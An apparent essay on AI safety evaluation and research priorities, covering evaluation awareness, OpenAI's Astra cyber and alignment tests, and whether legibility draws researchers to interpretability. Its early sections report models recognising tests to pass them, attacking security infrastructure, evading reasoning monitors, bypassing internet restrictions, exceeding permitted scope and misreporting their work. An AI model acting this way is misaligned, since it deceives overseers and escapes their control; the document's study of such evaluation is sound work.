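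Evaluation awareness can make a good result much less reliable than a bad one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, meaning that it would cause harm in real use. In an alignment test, 90% of misaligned models misbehave if they don't recognise the test, and so do 1% of harmless ones. The table shows what a developer should believe after the test.

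| Assumption | Chance of misalignment after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No model recognises the test | 2.5% | 96% |
| Misaligned models recognise it 80% of the time, and then behave well | 17% | 82% |
| The same, but 10% of harmless models misbehave | 19% | 31% |

In the second case, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass, but a failure is still a serious warning. The last row is an exception because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may also behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. If harmless models often do this, alarming results are also much weaker evidence of danger.

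OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how hard good results have become to interpret. The company built a test in which a model faces extremely difficult hacking tasks and can attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI had worked on Astra's alignment throughout its training, which may explain the improvement. But METR had said that this pattern could also worry it.

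OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This would be true even of a model that couldn't recognise tests, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, so monitoring may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If monitoring caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra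 can evade monitors comes from tests in which the company told the model to do so, so the real effect on flags may be much smaller.

Anthropic has steered Claude to be less aware of being tested, which can partly correct for this but requires access to the model's activations. Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators publish a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which takes little effort and doesn't require that access.

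### From a result to a claim of safety

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used dangerous-capability tests to argue that their models were safe enough. The companies usually didn't explain why the results supported that conclusion, especially for biological and cyber threats, where models often scored well. He also thought that the companies weren't getting the models' best performance in tests, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how much this mattered.

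A model can fail a capability test just because the testers used poor prompts or tools. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company therefore has to describe how hard it tried to elicit that ability and say in advance what result would change its conclusion.

Two reviews found gaps in evaluation reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

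In its report on Sol, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, that OpenAI had to approve the post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it changed none of its conclusions in response to the review, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

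Even an imperfect test can be valuable if it changes a decision for the better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
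- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, after internal evaluations of Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model was at this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

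Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Security experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and separately combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

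On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, a first for one of its models. When it released the model two days later, it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The private test and the experts' work were better evidence than the perfect ExploitBench score, though the score would have made the best headline.

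It's harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have done without the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause can't be credited to test scores. OpenAI had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February and would probably have done so again. The August slowdown and the special limits on access are much harder to explain without the tests. OpenAI might have discovered Astra's abilities some other way, but quite possibly after customers had access to them.

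Tests also helped OpenAI check its safeguards. On OpenAI's set of prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve, which is a good reason to have separate filters and monitoring.

The tests changed the terms of the release and delayed it by some weeks. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the evaluations and decided that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and the rating didn't give anyone outside the company a veto.

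### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permitted scope and on how it reported its work to users.

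Evaluation awareness most threatens tests like these, which measure what the model tends to do. But this result was alarming, so it remains mostly convincing. If a model misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, its developer has little reason to expect better behavior in real use.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. Three days earlier, it had reported that another model had bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it added further precautions. An October launch might have been delayed anyway. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

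Neither of these explains why OpenAI cancelled the release instead of just delaying it. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which was a commercially useful improvement. Without tests of honesty and scope, OpenAI could easily have seen that persistence as progress. I think this is the best case so far of an alignment evaluation changing a major decision. The benefit may be temporary, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, and the company could fix the test results without fixing the cause.

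Outsiders also learned about these tests mainly through their consequences. The decision came with a description of the faults but no headline score, so the work behind it was much less legible than a public benchmark at the time it helped.

### What followed the UK institute's finding

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6 Astra. It found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation, Mint reports. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the intended target relies on. The institute stressed that it had attacked no real systems.

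OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its limits. The institute's result suggests the opposite, although the two organisations used different scenarios. Desai and colleagues found the same problem with benchmarks, but here it appears in tests that could affect a release. OpenAI's results alone would have given too favourable a view of Astra, so a second, independent evaluator was worth having.

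It's much less clear that the finding changed a decision, because it became public more than three weeks after the release. OpenAI may have seen it earlier and strengthened its monitoring in response, but there is no public evidence of this, and OpenAI could equally have acted because of its own tests and the Hugging Face incident.

### When companies have to test

Some of the demand for evaluations comes from rules that AI companies set for themselves and can rewrite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, requires tests before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Since Astra, OpenAI has also had an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too, and Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence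 for safety across the industry.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks, but the article sets no test score that would bar a model's release.

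Requiring companies to test their models doesn't ensure that the tests are good. *Audit Cards* found that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. A company under a deadline may then choose the cheapest accepted test, even if the result couldn't change its plans. Testing also has drawbacks. In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems, and OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought great expense and delay.

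These rules affect how much an additional researcher or dollar contributes. If a company has to run a test anyway, a grant that pays for it mostly saves the company money. Philanthropists would probably achieve more by funding work that companies have less reason to fund, such as checking whether the required tests are valid or paying evaluators who can publish without a company's approval.

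## Whether legibility or something else attracts the effort, and how to test it

Some of the demand for evaluations comes from rules that require companies to test their models, regardless of how easy the results are to read. Critics who blame legibility therefore have to show that the popular work would have attracted less effort if it had been just as tractable but harder for outsiders to judge. Researchers have suggested at least half a dozen other reasons why people choose interpretability, and nobody seems to have run a good test to separate them.

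### Why people say interpretability is popular

The 2024 essay *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests that interpretability is popular because companies that can see inside their models can find inefficiencies and build stronger ones. It compares this to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The essay attributes that spending to military use, since landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city.

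Several people who discussed the essay doubted this. One commenter didn't think interpretability had yet led to a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter thought company leaders find interpretability far more appealing than "weird philosophy" but far less appealing than training models on human feedback, which makes products better. Another participant thought commercial motives influence a lot of safety work at AI companies, but doubted that they bring mechanistic interpretability much extra money. Somebody objected that Chris Olah's research may have improved the way many engineers think about neural networks, as a good linear algebra textbook does, even if nobody can trace a product to it. That may be true, but companies have little reason to pay for a benefit that also reaches their competitors.

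The commenter who made the comparison with human feedback had a simpler explanation, which is that interpretability offers well-defined projects where people can make progress and quickly find out whether they were right. Most other work that might help align very advanced AI lacks these advantages, and the commenter called it "utterly soul grinding". The commenter also often argues that the field looks for answers where searching is easiest rather than where they are likely to be, so someone can accept this explanation and still think the effort is badly placed.

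One commenter gave the critics' explanation, which is that interpretability lets researchers show they have done real work on alignment, and most people agree that it counts as progress. The commenter added that universities reward impressive work more readily than useful theory, because it is harder to tell what counts as progress on a theory.

Interpretability also prepares people for well-paid jobs. One participant was confident that a fair number of young researchers choose it because it teaches them ordinary machine learning engineering skills. The participant added that Anthropic and Google DeepMind know how to evaluate such work, and may hope that some of the junior people they train will later help build more capable models. Another commenter found this hiring motive plausible for Anthropic but not for Google DeepMind. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already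 like machine learning engineering may be drawn to the safety research that most resembles it. In a later review, the essay's author mostly stood by the original argument, but acknowledged that it had left out job training and ease of evaluation as explanations.

Work that a company's managers can easily judge is legible to a narrower audience than the public. A manager with a machine learning background can assess an experiment on a model's features more easily than an essay on how an AI should reason about its own goals. If managers' judgements drive interpretability's growth, the colourful displays that appeal to journalists may have little to do with it.

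In 2025, Neel Nanda gave some further reasons in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, who conducted it, lists three in his summary of why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular:

- it is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning that technically minded people find the puzzle hard to resist;
- it has better teaching material than newer areas of safety research;
- beginners need less computing power than they would for most machine learning research.

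Nanda also thinks that most safety researchers are bad at marketing, while he and several others in interpretability are fairly good at it. He says interpretability has a disproportionate number of flashy results. Few of the people who told him they were excited by the Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge asked whether a prompt could have produced the same behaviour, though he suspects that it couldn't quite. Newcomers can start with free online computing, and in his experience a few months of supervision are often enough for them to produce a paper for a top conference. Wentworth's Bob took about as long to produce his first tangible outputs.

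Potts wrote in August 2025 that interpretability researchers were accustomed to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", which counts against the view that the area is simply fashionable. This isn't strong evidence, because people tend to notice criticism of their own field and he was writing in its defence. But it suggests that the area's rewards come from particular audiences, and that many other people are unimpressed by the same results.

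### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. They still predict different things when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Traction and fast feedback | People leave a line of work when it stops making progress, even if its results are still easy to show |
| Legibility to outsiders | The same finding earns more money or higher scores when researchers present it in a form outsiders can easily read |
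| Transferable skills | Interest rises and falls with engineering salaries, and people with secure careers show less of it |
| Ease of judging for company managers | The work shrinks at a company when managers from another background take over, although its results and its public reputation are unchanged |
| Commercial usefulness | Companies move staff to whichever findings improve their products, and keep the best ones secret |
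| Fascination | People go on doing the work in their spare time, without pay or publication |
| Good teaching material | Entry jumps after a new course appears, and a good course on another agenda draws people there |
| Low computing needs | Free computing power for newcomers shifts them towards other agendas |

Interpretability's growth does little on its own to distinguish the explanations, because nearly every row of the table predicts it. AI control is more informative because its experiments produce numbers that outsiders can read, and researchers can quickly find out whether a safeguard worked. If either legibility or fast feedback were enough to draw many researchers to an area, control should be crowded, but the counts include only nine conference papers and 11 staff. The most likely reason is that researchers only began to develop control as a separate area around the end of 2023.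 Nanda lists it among the newer areas that lack good teaching material, so we could test this explanation by checking whether control grows after somebody writes a thorough course.

Some of the explanations in the table fit evaluations badly. Long tests of AI agents can need a lot of computing power, and few people describe writing test questions as an absorbing puzzle. Evaluations and interpretability are both legible and give fast feedback, which is some reason to take those two explanations more seriously than the rest. But because both areas have both features, comparing them can't show which feature matters.

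### Brain scans and bad explanations

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues tested something close to the critics' charge on a different subject. They asked people to rate explanations of well-known psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

1. The researchers wrote a good explanation and a bad one for each finding. The bad one merely restated the finding in other words.
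2. They made a second version of each by adding some neuroscience, such as a remark about activity in the frontal lobes, that had no bearing on the argument.
3. They showed these explanations to people without training, to students on a neuroscience course and to experts, and asked how satisfying they were.

People without training preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad ones considerably more satisfying to them. The students were also swayed by it, but the experts were not.

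In *Seeing Is Believing*, also from 2008, McCabe and Castel tested the effect of pictures. Students read invented news articles whose conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. Students thought the reasoning was better when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

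The effect of pictures has not replicated. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael and colleagues, 2013) reports ten attempts to repeat the finding with nearly 2,000 people. When the team combined their data with the original results, the image had little or no effect. This weakens the critics' intuition about attractive pictures. Technical statements that sound like deeper explanations seem to persuade people without training instead, and "the model represents deception in this direction" may have that effect without a picture.

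These experiments apply only partly to interpretability. The brain images in the invented articles added no evidence, but a feature display is usually part of the evidence, so a reader who finds it convincing may be reasoning well. The studies also asked participants for their opinion of a short text, whereas a funder reads more carefully and can ask someone else for advice.

The experts' good performance helps the defenders' case somewhat, because specialists review most papers. But the neuroscientists could recognise an irrelevant remark about the frontal lobes because they knew what the frontal lobes do. Machine learning researchers had no comparable knowledge when saliency maps became popular, and many trusted the maps until Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests. In a young field, even specialists may be misled as Weisberg's students were.

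### Reviewers and patient funders

If reviewers dislike unfamiliar ideas, researchers have a reason to stay in established areas, whatever their results look like. Boudreau and colleagues tested whether reviewers do in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real research grant competition at a medical school, randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, and collected 2,130 assessments. They measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined subject keywords that had not appeared together in earlier research.

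Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

The penalty for novelty supports part of Wentworth's account, since attempts on hard problems that nobody knows how to approach usually look unfamiliar. But novelty isn't the same as being hard to read. The first paper on sparse autoencoders for language models was fairly novel and very legible, and the hundredth essay on a familiar conceptual problem may be neither. The other finding counts against the view that specialists protect their own area. If it holds for AI safety, interpretability researchers should give interpretability proposals the lowest scores, and people in slightly more distant fields should score them more generously. The findings may not carry over, though, because proposals in medicine lead to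 experiments, whereas some of the safety research that critics want more of is conceptual.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines what happens when funders are more patient. It compares biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes funded people for several years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. The NIH grants were shorter and tied to a specific project.

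The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. They also produced more flops, as one would expect from people taking more risks. These results are encouraging for a funder who wants Alice to keep working on eliciting latent knowledge. She might have done so if her sponsors had promised her five years of funding regardless of what she found in the first.

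However, Azoulay and colleagues didn't assign scientists to funders at random. The institute chose people it expected to do well, and even a careful comparison may not remove that advantage. It also gave them freedom, long grants and good feedback, so tolerance of failure may not have been what helped. The result is also hard to apply here because the researchers measured success by citations. Their study shows that patient funding can produce more visible successes in biology, but not that it produces valuable work that nobody outside the area can recognise.

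### How 53 experts ranked the areas

The headcounts could be compared with a ranking of research areas by people who know them well. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed one. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

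The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. One, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's promise, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

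| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
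| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Embedded agency (a topic in agent foundations) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

The experts rated tests for dangerous capabilities and deception extremely highly. Dangerous-capability evaluations made up only 2% of the safety papers in the conference count, so these experts would probably want more of them. This does not support critics who think too many people work on evaluations in general.

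Applying interpretability to real problems ranked 13th, but feature and circuit analysis, which produces the area's best-known pictures, ranked 60th. The respondents considered eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice abandoned, more important than feature and circuit analysis and slightly more tractable. They ranked Bob's subject, debate, a little above Alice's. If the ratings are right, Alice's funders would have done better to keep her on her original problem than to move her to circuits, and Bob's choice was also reasonable.

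The ratings may well be wrong, because so few people gave them. Three people rated the importance of the tests that ranked second. Seven rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and they disagreed so much that a rough 95% interval for their average runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale. The only ranked area that respondents disagreed about more was building verifiable and robust AI architectures.

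For the survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, and asked them to choose topics matching their expertise. Most respondents were therefore probably rating something close to their own work, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check for favouritism. That makes the low rating of feature and circuit analysis more interesting, because its raters were presumably familiar with it and may have been inclined to like it. The survey closed on March 4, 2025, when the negative results on autoencoders were only just appearing.

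Legibility could still affect the tractability scores, because tractability was worded in terms of *measurable* advances within two years. An area can therefore lose points because its progress is slow or because it is hard to measure. Access control, which includes securing the interfaces that people and programs use to reach a model, was joint third for importance but dropped to 44th overall because of its low tractability. Some of that drop is probably fair, since security often needs more than $10 million. But under this wording, a respondent who believed $10 million would help a lot, in ways nobody could measure, should also have given a low score.

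O'Brien and colleagues warn that without a ranking, funders may favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches over better work that gets less publicity. The experts they surveyed ranked evaluations near the top. Either some of the visible work deserves its high ranking, or the experts share the funders' bias, and the survey can't show which.

A better version would drop the word "measurable", recruit a few hundred raters, including both specialists in the area and people who work elsewhere, and report each group's scores separately. Raters should also say where the next ten researchers ought to go, because a rank doesn't show how many people an area needs. An area in second place might need only five. The results would support critics if experts consistently sent the next ten away from interpretability and evaluations, and defenders if the experts' answers roughly matched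 where people already go.

### Peer review as a test

Conferences have a lot of data on which research gets rewarded. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes review scores for both accepted and rejected papers on the website OpenReview. A researcher could sort several years of submissions by subject and compare the scores of interpretability and evaluation papers with those of other papers.

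Acceptance rates are a weak test of bias, because similar rates across subjects might mean either that reviewers are fair or that researchers have already crowded into the subjects reviewers favour. In the earlier model of agendas A and B, researchers move until the average rewards are equal. An observer comparing those rewards would find no bias, even if visibility had drawn far too many people to A.

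A better comparison uses papers that were barely accepted. If reviewers favour interpretability, they will accept some weak interpretability papers that they would have rejected on another subject, so the barely accepted interpretability papers should turn out worse than the barely accepted papers on other subjects. Somebody could check after three years whether other groups had reproduced each paper's main result, or had used its method for purposes other than further papers about the method.

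- Critics would gain support if, say, 20% of the barely accepted interpretability papers passed this check and 30% of the barely accepted papers on other safety subjects did.
- Defenders would gain support if the two figures were about the same, or if interpretability did better.

A study would need about 290 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The conference count included only 657 interpretability papers, and most were not close decisions. The study would probably need a few more years of papers, or to include interpretability work that has nothing to do with safety. It would also show only what reviewers favour. They could favour a subject because it is fashionable or because they work on it themselves, so the study would still need ratings of how easily outsiders can understand each paper.

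### The same result with and without the picture

An experiment can separate legibility from everything else by changing only the presentation. It could borrow its design from Weisberg and colleagues.

1. Take a set of real interpretability results. Add some unsound ones, such as features from a network whose parameters are random.
2. Write two versions of each. One has a feature display or a chart, and the other gives the same information in plain sentences and numbers.
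3. Assign the versions at random to grantmakers, conference reviewers and officials, and ask how much they would spend on follow-up work.

Raters should not know the purpose of the study or who did the research, since a famous laboratory's name could easily affect their ratings more than a picture would. The invented ratings below, out of 7, show three possible outcomes.

| | Sound results | Unsound results |
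|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 4 | 3 |
| Illustrated version, if pictures have no effect | 4 | 3 |
| Illustrated version, if pictures only persuade | 5 | 4 |
| Illustrated version, if pictures help raters judge | 5 | 2 |

Critics expect pictures to raise the ratings of sound and unsound work alike. Defenders who think tractability explains the area's growth would expect little change. If pictures raise the ratings of sound work and lower those of unsound work, legibility affects reward but mostly in favor of sound work, which would support people who think legibility has some safety value of its own.

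This is probably the cheapest of the tests. It needs about 63 raters for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or fewer if each person rates many results. Finding that many grantmakers could be difficult, given how few Open Philanthropy said it had. A researcher could also recruit students or engineers, but they may be more easily persuaded than grantmakers, as the people without training were in the neuroscience study.

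The experiment would change how a finished result is presented, so it couldn't show whether people avoided harder problems because they expected to have nothing to present. A second experiment could address this by asking newcomers to choose between pairs of imaginary projects. One project might give answers every two weeks that only a supervisor would understand, while the other gives answers every six months that any funder could read. By also varying the pay, computing power and quality of teaching material, researchers could estimate how much each factor affects people's choices. However, newcomers may say they would take the useful project but then take the one that leads to a job.

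### What researchers did after the autoencoder results

The 2025 results on sparse autoencoders come close to a natural experiment on whether legibility attracts the effort. They made autoencoders look less promising as a practical tool, but the features were as easy to read as before. Linear probes, which are less interesting to look at, did better in the same tests.

Researchers who go where they can make progress should have moved from autoencoders to probes or another tractable problem, while those drawn to visible output should have stayed. To see which happened, one could count new preprints on each method every month, starting about six months after the results so that projects already under way had time to finish. First papers by new authors would be especially informative because newcomers have no earlier work on autoencoders to protect.

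Existing preprint counts are too coarse to test this because they combine mechanistic interpretability, autoencoders and probing. The combined total grew faster in 2025 than safety preprints as a whole, so the bad news evidently didn't shrink the area, but the total would have risen even if everyone had switched from autoencoders to probes. Google DeepMind's team did change direction, as the traction explanation predicts, but one team's decision is weak evidence about the hundreds of people who learned the method from its papers.

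If researchers kept working on autoencoders, critics would still have to rule out some innocent reasons. Anthropic still found autoencoders useful for exploring a model, and some researchers may believe they can fix the method. Nanda argues that techniques that eventually work very well often start out much worse than the alternatives. Critics would have a stronger case if most of the new papers just displayed more features without comparing autoencoders to a simpler method.

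### Predictions that come due

When making each grant, funders could also record the probability that, within five years, at least two AI companies will have used the project's results to decide whether to release a model or how to protect it. Someone who doesn't know the prediction would later check whether this had happened.

Suppose grantmakers estimate an average 60% chance of success both for 50 projects with attractive early results and for 50 without. If 30% of the attractive projects and 60% of the others succeed, the grantmakers were overrating whatever made the first group attractive, which would be good evidence for the critics. If 60% of both groups succeed, the early results didn't mislead the grantmakers. Funders could reward accurate forecasts and use the same records to make the retrospective payments that Yudkowsky proposed.

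Grantmakers would also have to register predictions for proposals they reject. A rejected project that somebody else funds, or that its author completes anyway, gives the only direct evidence of what the grantmakers missed. Few projects that need a large team will be completed after a rejection. Five years is also a long time in a field where some people expect transformative AI sooner.

### Safety value has no agreed measure

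Each of these tests measures success with a substitute for safety value. Replication shows that a result is true, but not that it is useful. A method that companies use may save them money without making anyone safer. Experts' ratings depend on what the experts have been able to see. Each substitute also favors legible work, because somebody has to observe a success in order to record it. For example, a conceptual argument made in an informal conversation that led a developer to drop a dangerous idea would score zero on most of these measures.

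Nobody can judge the safety value of research by waiting to see which work prevents a catastrophe. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of a global disaster from 10% to 9.9%. That would be an enormous achievement for a few dozen people. But we would need to observe about 1.4 million worlds with the programme and another 1.4 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect from outcomes.

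It is easier to test whether legibility attracts reward than whether the reward is excessive. The experiment that presents the same result in two versions holds safety value fixed, so it can test whether presentation changes what people would pay without measuring that value. It can show that legibility matters without showing how many researchers work on interpretability because of it. Judging whether too many do requires some view of safety value.

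People who have thought hard about safety value disagree about it by large factors, and more data would resolve only part of the disagreement. The expert survey used a threshold of 100 deaths, while Dai and Yudkowsky are mainly worried about extinction. A research area that does a lot to prevent disasters on the survey's scale may do little to prevent extinction. Even if Shah and Yudkowsky agreed about what an experiment found, they would value it differently because they have different views of humanity's chances.
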